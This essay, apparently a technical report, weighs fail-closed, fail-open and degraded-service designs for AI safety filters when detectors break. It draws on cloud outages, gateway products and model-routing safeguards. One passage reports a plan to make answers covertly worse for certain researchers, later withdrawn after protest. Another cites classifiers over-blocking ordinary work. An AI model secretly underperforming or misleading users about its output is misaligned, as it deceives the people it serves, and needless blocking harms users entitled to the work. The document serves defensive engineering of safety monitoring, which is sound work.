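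Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* allows time limits from 1 to 30 seconds. Its sample statistics show 13 rejections on policy grounds, plus one caused by a timeout and one by an invalid reply. An operator of an AI filter would want the same breakdown. The current edition of Envoy's *External Authorization* gives the time limit and the counters, while an older edition of Envoy's documentation states the default explicitly.

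These defaults are decent evidence that failing closed is a reasonable starting point, but an AI filter differs from both systems. When a Kubernetes webhook fails, an engineer can't install a change but software that is already running mostly keeps running, whereas customers lose the chat immediately when a chat filter fails closed. Envoy is the closer comparison because it checks live requests, although looking up a permission usually takes much less computation than running a neural network.

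Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises operators to let webhooks that modify a request fail open, and to have a separate check validate the result. The pharmacy could do the same. If the service that replaces card numbers with placeholders were down, messages would still go to a local card finder, which would block only those that contained a card number, so other customers wouldn't notice the outage.

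### Every detector as a point of failure

The obvious objection to failing closed is that every detector that must answer can stop the whole service, and small losses of availability add up. Faults outside the detector can stop it too. In the forum thread *RBAC Fails closed if service related to envoyExtAuthHttp is deleted*, an operator of Istio, a networking system built on Envoy, complains that one deleted service entry or one mistyped name blocks all traffic. The reply is that access control always fails closed, but the operator can choose which requests need the check. If the pharmacy required the check only for its chat, a broken filter would stop the chat but not the page where customers track their parcels.

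A check that fails closed can also block its own repair. The Kubernetes documentation describes a webhook that rejects the request to restart its own server on another machine, and pairs of webhooks that cannot start because each has to approve the other. Exempting the webhook's own servers from the check prevents this. A company whose engineers diagnose outages with an AI assistant could have the same problem if the assistant depended on the failed filter.

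Defenders of failing closed reply that operators can make detector errors rare, for example by running several copies of the detector behind a load balancer. Portal requires at least two copies when it fails closed, and keeps at least one available during planned maintenance. The spare hardware costs very little for a card finder but a lot for a model the size of Uber's, which needs an accelerator chip. Extra copies also don't help when they share a fault, such as an expired key or a corrupt policy file.

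Retries deal with brief faults. At 50 requests per second, 99% of calls to Uber's detector finished within 104 ms, not counting the network. A 250 ms deadline therefore leaves room for two attempts of 125 ms each. If the network added no more than 21 ms, only about one message in a hundred would need the second attempt, and those customers would wait longer. The greater danger is overload. If every call times out and the gateway retries each one, the detector receives twice as many calls when it can least handle them. The gateway should therefore cap retries at a small share of traffic.

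A local detector, running beside the gateway, avoids rate limits and outages at another company. Rules in code cost almost nothing to run this way, and the corrected card finder has a known maximum amount of work per message. A learned detector needs its own memory and usually an accelerator, and the pharmacy's staff would have to update it themselves. Choosing a smaller model to save money can cause more lost messages than running locally prevents. The smallest model Uber tried would have lost customers far more messages through wrong verdicts than occasional timeouts would have.

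## The case for failing open

A pharmacy whose filter fails closed turns every customer away whenever the detector breaks. Supporters of failing open think this does more harm than letting messages through unchecked until the detector recovers.

### Why let unchecked messages through

Their argument starts from the fact that nearly all traffic is legitimate. Suppose, as before, that the pharmacy receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that the detector is down for two hours. About 8,333 messages arrive in that time. Failing closed refuses all of them, 8 harmful and 8,325 legitimate.

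The filter is also only one layer, because the model behind it refuses some harmful requests by itself. Let $h$ be the harmful share of the traffic and $r$ the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If errors have nothing to do with content, failing closed is the better choice only if answering a harmful request is worse than blocking a legitimate one by a factor of more than

$$\frac{1-h}{h\,(1-r)}.$$

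With $h = 0.1\%$ and no refusals, the factor is 999, as in the case for failing closed. If the model refuses 91.5% of harmful requests, as Astra did on OpenAI's cyber tests, the factor rises to about 11,750. But trained refusals are much less effective against some requests. In the comparison with activation probes, they caught only 4.7% of harmful requests disguised as persuasion. At that rate the factor is 1,048, so refusals add little as a second layer. They don't help with card numbers at all, since the harm is done once the model's provider receives them.

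Even a working filter misses things. If its miss rate is $m$ and it is down for a share $u$ of the time, failing open raises the overall miss rate to

$$m + u\,(1-m).$$

If a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests fails open and is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, its overall miss rate would rise to 10.09%. For a filter that misses only 0.1%, the same downtime would roughly double the miss rate. Failing open therefore adds proportionally more risk to an excellent filter than to a mediocre one. Both estimates would be far too low if attackers could cause the errors.

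Refusing everyone also harms people who depend on the service. The customer who wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner may be asking at night, when no pharmacist is on duty. If the chat refuses to answer, she may take the ibuprofen anyway, and the combination can cause serious bleeding.

Finally, a filter that causes outages is likely to be removed, which also removes the protection it gave when its detector worked. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. After the Cloudflare outage described below, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent, but these don't show how many companies left a protection switched off. On Microsoft's support forum, Jha recommended in April 2026 that a customer with a production service apply to have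 content filtering disabled. The complaint was about false blocks, but an outage would presumably annoy customers at least as much.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Requests to Google Cloud's APIs pass through a system that checks authorisation, policy and quotas. Its core program, Service Control, failed on 12 June 2025, causing an outage across much of Google Cloud. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to code for extra quota checks added two weeks earlier. Google had released the code region by region, but the kind of policy change needed to make it run did not occur during the rollout.

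At about 10:45 Pacific time, an update introduced a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region, and customers received 503 errors.

Service Control crashed on an error that its code did not handle, and it could not approve requests once it had crashed. Google does not describe any decision to make it fail closed. A fail-open setting inside Service Control would not have helped, because the program that had to read the setting kept crashing.

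Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code came with a "red button" that could switch off this part of the policy check, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere, in effect making the check fail open by hand. Recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in us-central1, a large region where the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded their shared database. thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025), a summary of Google's first report, gives the length of the incident as three hours, while Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) gives 7 hours 27 minutes, measured until Google marked it resolved.

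Google then promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to roll out policy data gradually and to put every change to critical programs behind a switch that is off by default. The promise to fail open does not list the checks it covers. Google almost certainly did not mean to include authorisation, since skipping that check could expose one customer's data to another.

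### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and inspects traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which site owners can use to block automated visitors. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make predictions. Cloudflare sends out a new version of this file every few minutes.

On 18 November a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The software had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, and they failed differently. In the newer one, the code did not handle a failure to load the file, so the program crashed and visitors got 5xx errors on any traffic that depended on the bot check.

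The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that ignored the score were unaffected, but sites that used it to block bots turned away large numbers of real people, because a zero caused by the error had the same effect as a real verdict. Their owners had not chosen to fail closed, and most could not have known that the zeros were meaningless.

Errors began between 11:20 and 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours later. Cloudflare restored the last services at 17:06. (A later plan, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), gives approximately two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with that timeline.)

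The incident weakens the claim that operators soon find a fault when a check fails closed. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. They were not confident that the bot file was the cause until 13:37, over two hours later.

In its November report, Cloudflare promised more switches for turning features off, stricter checks on its own configuration files and a review of how each proxy module handles errors. It promised to fail open only after another outage on 5 December, which it traced to a change made while trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Anthropic's Claude.ai was among the services that reported problems, according to TechInformed.

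After its December 5 outage, Cloudflare announced "fail-open" error handling to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in all critical components that handle traffic (quoted in Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, 2025). The same post notes that this outage and the earlier one both began with work meant to improve security, so Cloudflare had been trading one risk for another.

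Cloudflare's position has since changed again. It declared the repair programme complete in May 2026, and sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), a third-party summary, reports that the company now prefers to "fail stale" over failing either open or closed. A component that fails stale keeps working with older data. Engineers ended the November outage in much the same way, by restoring an earlier version of the feature file.

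### How far a safety filter resembles a quota or bot check

All three check live requests, most of which are legitimate, and depend on configuration that changes often and spreads quickly. The bot check is the closer match to a safety filter, since it is a learned detector whose score site owners compare with a threshold. A safety filter with a corrupt policy file could fail in the same ways as Cloudflare's two proxies.

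Failing open is riskier for an AI safety filter than for a quota check or a bot check. If a quota check fails open, some customers use more computing than they should, and the provider can work out afterwards who they were. If a bot check fails open, a program may read pages that the owner wanted to reserve for people. That can be damaging, but one unchecked request rarely does lasting harm. If a safety filter fails open, a single answer containing a wrong dose or working malware can do lasting harm.

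Cloudflare wanted some checks to fail closed. In the November outage its login service, Access, did so, and Cloudflare reassured customers that nobody whose login failed had reached the application it protected. A safety filter falls between a bot check and a login, depending on what it looks for. The pharmacy's filter for off-topic questions is close to the bot check, while a filter for requests for help with chemical weapons is closer to the login.

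An outage of a large safety filter offers a more direct comparison. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service behind all Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. Google Cloud (2026) reports higher error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes but does not say how many requests failed. The disruption also affected products built on Gemini, including the AI agent for Google Cloud's own customer support.

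Pay-as-you-go customers mostly received status 429, which normally means that the client has used up its allowance. A developer who saw it would probably have checked her own usage first.

Google's remedies this time were validation checks during rollouts and better alerts on critical dependencies. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, it had promised that quota checks would fail open, but it made no such promise for the safety filter. This may not reflect a considered policy, since the report doesn't discuss failing open. Still, anyone who cites the June 2025 promise in support of failing open should also mention that Google didn't extend it to the safety filter.

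### What AI products do on an error

Among four products whose documentation covers the question, three let the operator choose and the fourth fails open:

| Product and setting | On a violation | On a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| TrueFoundry, "Enforce" | Block | Block |
| TrueFoundry, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" | Block | Let through |
| TrueFoundry, "Audit" | Let through and log | Let through |
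| AISIX (API7), `fail_open: false` (default) | Block | Block |
| AISIX (API7), `fail_open: true` | Block | Let through and record the reason |
| Hadrian, `on_timeout` and `on_error` set to `block` (default) | Block, warn, log or redact, by category | Block |
| Hadrian, both set to `allow` | Block, warn, log or redact, by category | Let through |
| Microsoft's content filter on Azure | Block | Let through, with an error object in the response |

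The AISIX rows assume that the filter is enforcing its verdicts. In monitor mode, an unreachable detector service doesn't stop the request.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the practice of failing open in October 2024, and Microsoft's documentation still described it in April 2026. A customer who wants to fail closed can discard any response that contains the error object. This protects the user from an unfiltered response, but the model has already processed any card number in the prompt.

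TrueFoundry recommends that operators start a new filter in "Audit" mode to see what it would catch, then switch to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", which fails open, so that an outage at the detector's provider does not stop the application. Operators who need strict compliance would move to "Enforce" last. This is good advice for an ordinary chat service, but a service that handles dangerous requests from its first day would need to start with "Enforce".

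The settings can also differ between checks and between types of failure. In a sample configuration from Hadrian, the prompt check blocks on a timeout but uses a third option, `log_and_allow`, for other errors. The response check blocks on errors. The prompt check uses OpenAI and the response check uses Amazon, so an outage at OpenAI would let prompts through while Amazon's detector still checked the responses. This would be a reasonable compromise for the pharmacy, as long as the tools had their own checks and a local card finder had removed any card numbers first.

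Treating timeouts differently from other errors is harder to justify, because a timeout and a server crash give the pharmacy equally little reason to trust or distrust the user.

AISIX likewise has separate settings for detectors that call an outside service: `fail_open` for prompts and `output_fail_open` for responses. Its keyword and personal-data filters run inside the gateway and use one setting for both prompts and responses. In older versions that setting had no effect on these filters, and an operator might have left it at `true` without noticing. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, a filter left at `true` starts letting through content that the gateway cannot read as soon as the operator upgrades. API7 advises reviewing these settings before upgrading.

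### Making unchecked traffic visible

Critics of failing open object that nobody can see what got through. This is a strong objection to the short `is_safe` function in the case for failing closed, but an operator can fail open without losing track of unchecked messages:

```
function check_or_mark(message):
    result = run(detector, message)
    if result is a SCORE:
        return decide(result, policy)
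    save(message, user, time, cause of error, status = "unchecked")
    add 1 to unchecked_count
    return ALLOW
```

The application then saves the model's answer next to the message, also marked as unchecked. The order of the last lines matters because the filter must save a copy of the message before the model receives it. If saving fails, the calling code should block the message, since otherwise nobody could find it again. A failure in the record store can therefore also stop the chat, so a file on the gateway's own disk is safer than a remote database.

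The number of unchecked messages triggers the alarm. The pharmacy receives about 69 messages a minute on average, so if 1% of checks time out, three or four messages go unchecked every five minutes. An alarm set at 20 unchecked messages in five minutes would not go off at that rate, but after a complete failure it would go off in under 20 seconds. The alarm should not run on the system it monitors. The June 2025 outage also took down Google's own status service, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour, and some customers got no warning because their monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

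Existing products do part of this. When AISIX lets traffic through on an error, it adds the cause to the usage record, for example `lakera_timeout`, and increases a counter that can trigger an alert. But if several checks fail on one request, it records only the first cause. If an operator has configured the gateway to release streamed answers that outgrow its buffer, AISIX doesn't record those answers as unchecked, so a record with no cause listed doesn't prove that a detector read everything.

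Microsoft's error object is easy to miss, because an unfiltered response can have the same stop reason as an ordinary answer. Microsoft has also renamed the field that holds the error, from `content_filter_result` in its November 2025 documentation to `content_filter_results` in the April 2026 edition. Client code should check for both names, and a test with a fake response of each kind would take a few minutes to write.

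Once the detector works again, it can scan the saved messages and answers. Cloudflare did something similar in November 2025, when its email filter lost a source of information about senders. The filter kept delivering mail, but it detected spam less accurately and some automatic moves of messages failed. Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages.

The backlog takes time to clear because new traffic still needs checking. If an outage lasts $T$, traffic arrives at rate $\lambda$ and the detector can handle $\mu$, scanning the backlog takes

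$$T \times \frac{\lambda}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

A detector that can handle 1.5 times its normal traffic would need four hours to catch up after a two-hour outage. The pharmacy should scan the backlog at a limited rate, starting with conversations in which the assistant used a tool. Sending the whole backlog at once could overload the detector. Google's restarting servers overloaded their database in June 2025, and a backlog of logins slowed Cloudflare's dashboard again after the original fault was over. The pharmacy could also send the backlog to a slower, more accurate detector, since no customer is waiting for those verdicts.

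To scan text later, the operator has to keep it. Microsoft does not store prompts or responses for content filtering, so an Azure customer must save her own copies. Those copies may include card numbers and medical details that the filter would normally have removed. The pharmacy should encrypt them, limit who can read them and delete them after the scan.

### What a later scan cannot repair

The pharmacy can still undo some damage when the scan finds it. It can change a leaked password, suspend an account or restore an order that has not yet shipped. It can also delete a harmful answer from the stored conversation, so that the model doesn't build on it when the customer returns.

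But once another company has received a card number, the pharmacy can only ask it to delete the number and tell the customer to replace her card. If the model has written working malware, the user already has a copy. An order that left the warehouse an hour ago is on its way to the wrong address. The scan will also miss some harmful answers, which will stay in the records as apparently safe.

Medical advice shows the limit of scanning answers after they are sent most clearly. Suppose the model told the customer that ibuprofen was fine with her blood thinner, and the scan flags the answer four hours later. If she was logged in, a pharmacist can phone her and may still prevent harm, but the pharmacy has no way to reach her if she used the chat anonymously.

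## The case for degraded service

When a safety filter breaks, a pharmacy's AI service that fails open may give a customer dangerous advice, while one that fails closed gives her none. Supporters of degraded service see failing open and failing closed as two ends of a range, and think the right point on it depends on the harm the broken detector guards against. A broken detector for off-topic requests will probably do no worse than let someone get a birthday poem, whereas a broken detector for card numbers may cause permanent damage. A single setting for both detectors would therefore be too strict for off-topic requests or too lax for card numbers.

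### Backup detectors

The most direct option is a second detector that takes over when the first returns no verdict. Suppose the backup is mediocre, missing 30% of harmful messages and wrongly blocking 3% of legitimate ones. In the two-hour outage considered earlier, 8,333 messages arrived, of which about 8 were harmful:

| Response to the outage | Legitimate messages blocked | Harmful messages that reach the model |
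|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 8,325 | 0 |
| Fail open | 0 | 8 |
| Use the backup | About 250 | 2 or 3 |

Even this backup avoids most of the damage at either extreme, but only if it keeps working when the main detector doesn't. Let the main detector be down for a share $u_1$ of the time and the backup for a share $u_2$. If a share $s$ of the main detector's downtime has a cause that also stops the backup, both are down for

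$$u_1\,[\,s + (1-s)\,u_2\,].$$

With $u_1 = 0.1\%$, $u_2 = 0.5\%$ and no shared causes, the pharmacy would have no detector for under three minutes a year. If 10% of the downtime has a shared cause, that rises to 55 minutes. Separating the two detectors therefore matters much more than making the backup especially reliable. The backup needs its own hosting company, its own API key and its own copy of the policy file, which the pharmacy should update later than the main one. Products with different names can still share a cause of failure. TrueFoundry's built-in moderation calls OpenAI, so using OpenAI's moderation service as its backup would leave the pharmacy with only one detector.

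A backup detector from the same model family as the main one may misjudge the same messages. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes this risk for AI models that approve changes to cloud systems. The backup also needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.5 can mean something quite different on another detector.

Ordinary code makes a cheaper backup. The card finder, for example, can run inside the gateway. For weapons-related content, a list of banned phrases would be a poor backup, because it misses most rewordings and the operator may believe the service is still protected. Code can help there by allowing only requests in a fixed form. During an outage, the pharmacy could accept requests such as an order number entered in a box, and block free text.

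### Waiting for the detector to recover

The gateway can also let the model answer but hold the response until the detector works again. This suits email, where a customer won't notice a twenty-minute delay. In a chat, a five-second fault would delay about six customers, which is tolerable, but in a two-hour outage nearly everyone would leave before the answer came. The pharmacy therefore needs a maximum wait and another action for when it runs out. Holding the response also doesn't stop a card number in the prompt from reaching the model.

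Recovery can be the most dangerous stage of an outage. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents ran through a gateway while the model provider briefly returned errors. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's rate limit together every time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. A gateway that holds messages during a detector outage should test the detector with a single call, then release the rest gradually.

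A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a failing service for a while, which saves each customer from waiting for a timeout, and then makes a trial call to see whether the service has recovered. (Engineers call a breaker "open" when it has stopped the calls, which is unrelated to failing open.) For a safety filter, an operator can combine it with a short grace period in which messages pass unchecked:

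```
function after_failed_retry(now):
    if there was no error in the past hour:
        grace_ends = now + 30 seconds
    record an error at time now
    if now < grace_ends:
        save the message as unchecked
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK
```

At the pharmacy's normal rate, about 35 messages pass in 30 seconds. If one message in a thousand is harmful, about one harmful message would pass in every 29 outages. Without the condition about the past hour, a detector that failed and recovered every five minutes for two hours would get 24 grace periods, or 12 minutes of unchecked traffic. The gateway should also retry a failed check before it calls this function, because otherwise a single slow check could use up the grace period just before a real outage.

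This works well for restarts and brief network faults. During an outage as long as Google's or Cloudflare's in 2025, it would be almost the same as failing closed. It is a bad choice for any detector in which users can trigger errors, because it gives them 30 seconds without the detector whenever they choose.

### Restricting what the model can do

Instead of replacing the check, an operator can switch off some of the assistant's tools to limit the damage that an unchecked message could do. Customers can still ask about delivery times while the assistant can't cancel orders, issue refunds or read uploaded files. The gateway must enforce the restriction in code. The application should also tell the model about it, because otherwise the model may tell a customer that it has cancelled her order. Switching off tools doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as when it gives a wrong dose,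 and it removes the functions that many customers came for.

Answering with a weaker model works on a similar principle, but only for harms that grow with the model's ability. A model that can't write working malware is safer to leave unchecked than one that can. But a weaker model is riskier for the ibuprofen question, because it is more likely to get the interaction with a blood thinner wrong.

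### Claude Fable 5

Weaker-model routing already exists in production. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, where a classifier's flag triggers it, not a detector error. The launch announcement describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). When they flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic considered this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but said they were "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first.

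The response to a flagged request now varies with the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own classifiers and passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. Supporters of degraded service want operators to handle errors the way Anthropic already handles flagged requests.

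On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Refusals would have scored zero, so diverting the tasks preserved most of the performance. The comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, and if that is a plain average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

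Users complained almost at once. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) quotes Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist at the Gates Foundation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only "hello!", although the average was under 5% of sessions. When Fable 5 returned in July after US export restrictions interrupted access, it-daily's *False Positives* collected similar complaints from Reddit about ordinary programming work. These reports can't show how often the switch was wrong, but they suggest that the mistakes were concentrated among particular users.

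The angriest reaction was to degraded service that users couldn't see. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes Anthropic's plan, disclosed on page 13 of its system card, to make answers subtly worse for requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling". Anthropic soon apologised. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes its promise that such requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. The pharmacy should also tell customers when it has switched off part of its chat, and logs should record this too. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, records which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

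The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence about detector errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that, for developers who call Fable 5 through the API and turn on switching, only a classifier's decision to decline a request triggers a switch. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the developer receives that error. By the same rule, a classifier that crashed without declining anything would not trigger a switch. Fable 5 shows that a provider can move a request to a weaker model within one API call and label the answer, but an operator who wanted to do this after an error would face further problems.

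The weaker backup model can run out of capacity. When that happens, Anthropic returns the original refusal, and it advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. A pharmacy that had reserved enough for 5% of its traffic would need twenty times as much if the detector failed, because every message would then go to the backup model. The backup model may also depend on the same broken detector for its own protection. Switching models partway through a task is also awkward. In the June 2026 version of the service, if a tool on Anthropic's servers had already run when the classifier declined the request, Anthropic returned the refusal instead of passing the half-finished task to another model.

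### One policy table

The options are easier to judge together. Suppose the pharmacy's customer-service agent has four detectors. The secrets detector is a learned one that recognises passwords as well as card numbers, and the tone detector reads only the agent's replies. A reasonable policy for detector errors might be:

| Detector | Deadline | Backup | Final action if no detector works | Reason |
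|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related content | 400 ms | A classifier at another company, with its own 400 ms | Block, and offer the order-tracking page | One detailed answer could contribute to deaths, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Leaked secrets | 100 ms | The card finder and a rule for the shop's own keys, in the gateway | Block, and ask the customer to phone | Nobody can take back a number that another company has received |
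| Off-topic requests | 100 ms | None | Allow, but switch off cancellations and refunds | A poem costs little, but this detector also stops some attempts to misuse the tools |
| Tone | 100 ms | None | Allow, and scan the reply later | The pharmacy can apologise for a rude answer |

The deadlines are illustrative. Because the prompt checks run in parallel, the longest delay before the model starts is the 800 ms in the weapons row, not the sum of all the deadlines. A circuit breaker would cut this to about 400 ms during a long outage by sending messages straight to the backup.

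If several detectors fail at once, the strictest action applies. Take the customer who complains of a double charge, pastes in her card number and asks about ibuprofen. Suppose the server that runs the secrets and off-topic detectors has lost its network connection, while the weapons detector is working and finds nothing. After 100 ms the gateway switches off refunds and runs the card finder, which replaces her card number with a placeholder. The agent then answers the medical question, which is the more urgent of her two requests, and explains that a colleague will deal with the charge. If her message had also contained a password, the card finder would have missed it.

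The weapons row is the most debatable. Blocking every message is a severe measure for a pharmacy that may never receive a request about weapons. If the model's provider runs its own weapons filter, the pharmacy could reasonably allow messages with all tools switched off. A company that hosts a powerful model itself has no second filter and should keep the block.

### Rarely used paths

The main objection is that each extra path can also break, and operators rarely use or test these paths. In the table, two detectors have three possible states (working, on the backup, or failed) and the other two have two, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 36$ combinations. The pharmacy normally uses only one of them. A backup that runs for nine hours a year can have an expired key for months before anyone notices.

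Pandey and Singh make a similar point about gateways. Developers test controls such as retry rules and request counters while everything works, but the controls matter most, and are most likely to fail, when the provider is having problems. In one bug they collected, the gateway counted requests in progress but failed to subtract those that ended in an upstream error, so the count eventually reached its limit and the gateway refused every request. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it illustrates how such failures happen but not how common they are.

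Tests with a stub can cover all 36 combinations in the decision function, but they can't reveal an expired key or a backup that is too slow for full traffic. Supporters of degraded service therefore recommend planned failure drills, in which engineers break a component on purpose while they are watching. A drill for the weapons detector might go like this:

1. The team writes down what should happen. The backup should take over, no message should reach the model unchecked, the extra wait should stay below 800 ms, and the alarm should go off within a minute. One engineer has the authority to stop the drill, and will do so if the gateway blocks more than 5% of messages.
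2. On a weekday morning, with everyone at work, the engineer sets the gateway to treat every call to the main detector as a timeout. The main detector still receives each message, and the gateway still blocks whatever it flags, so the drill doesn't reduce anyone's protection.
3. The team sends three test messages. A question about an order should pass, a known harmful prompt should be blocked by the backup, and a message with a test card number should reach the model with a placeholder.
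4. The drill continues for ten minutes with all live traffic, about 690 messages. A drill on 5% of the traffic would be gentler but wouldn't show whether the backup can carry the full load.
5. The engineer disables the backup too, but only for a test account. The order question should now produce a 503 error with the code `filter_unavailable`, and the chat window should offer the order-tracking page.
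6. The engineer restores both detectors and checks that traffic returns to the main one and the alarm clears.
7. The team compares the two detectors' verdicts. At a false-block rate of 3%, the backup would have blocked about 21 legitimate messages. Ten minutes of traffic will probably contain at most one or two harmful messages, so the team has to measure the backup's misses on a prepared set of labelled examples.

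Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals also includes guidance for developers who want to test how their application handles a refusal. That test is worth running, but it would not exercise any of the pharmacy's error paths, because a refusal is a verdict.

Drills cover only the failures that somebody thought of. A team that had practised for timeouts could still have been unprepared for a policy with blank fields, like the one that stopped Google's Service Control, so a later drill should load a corrupt policy file. Between drills, the pharmacy can send 1% of its ordinary messages to the backup as well as to the main detector. At 1,000 messages a day, or one every 86 seconds, an expired key would show up within minutes instead of months. Drills take staff time, which is a good reason to keep the number of paths small. The off-topic and tone detectors have no backups in the table partly because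 each backup would need its own drill, and the harm it prevented would hardly justify one.

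## Can a learned detector be tested like ordinary code?

The drill for a backup detector ends with a test on labelled messages. Supporters of rules complain mainly that a learned detector may judge the same messages differently tomorrow, which would make the test of little use. Supporters of classifiers reply that a neural network is only arithmetic on fixed numbers, so the same input ought to give the same output.

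A detector's verdict on the same message can change for several reasons, each with its own remedy: the detector may pick its answer at random, the server's rounding errors may depend on how busy it is, the provider may have replaced the model, or harmless text around the message may affect the result.

### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then a step called sampling picks one. Suppose the pharmacy's guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% and "safe" 30%. With ordinary sampling, it blocks the message about seven times in ten. If an engineer sets the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0, sampling always picks the more probable token, so the model should block the message every time.

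The engineer can also skip sampling and read the probabilities directly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this with Llama Guard 3, comparing the model's scores for the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" and applying a threshold of 0.5. Activation probes and ordinary classifiers produce a score without sampling, so they don't have this problem. Random sampling is therefore a weak argument against learned detectors, because one setting turns it off.

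### Rounding errors that depend on other users

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

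The problem starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

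According to He and colleagues, the order of the additions varies because of batching, which means that a server processes several users' requests together. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order. The rounding errors in one customer's verdict therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers assume instead that the order varies because a graphics chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but the researchers reject this explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

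The remedy is to make the calculation "batch-invariant", which means adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds (62% longer than standard) after an improvement.

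Later work has looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single request that needs a repeatable answer forces its whole batch onto the slower software, and measured a resulting 56% fall in throughput. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard fast software and pads batches so that their shape doesn't vary, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant processing. It works best when many requests arrive at once and all of them need repeatable answers, as they would on a server that runs only a busy safety filter.

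The problem may not be fully solved. *Vosti* (2026) sets a strict standard that requires the model's raw scores to match to the last bit whenever the model, configuration, prompt and sampler state are the same. It tests two widely used inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, by varying how they process the same requests, for example by reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt. Both servers produced mismatched scores, even in the modes their developers offer for repeatable results. This could affect Uber's detector, which also reuses stored calculations.

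But a mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a filter's verdict. If rounding moves a score by at most 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5, only messages that score between 0.499 and 0.501 can get a different verdict. A detector that outputs a single token can also diverge only at that token, rather than at any of the hundreds that a judge produces when it writes out its reasoning first.

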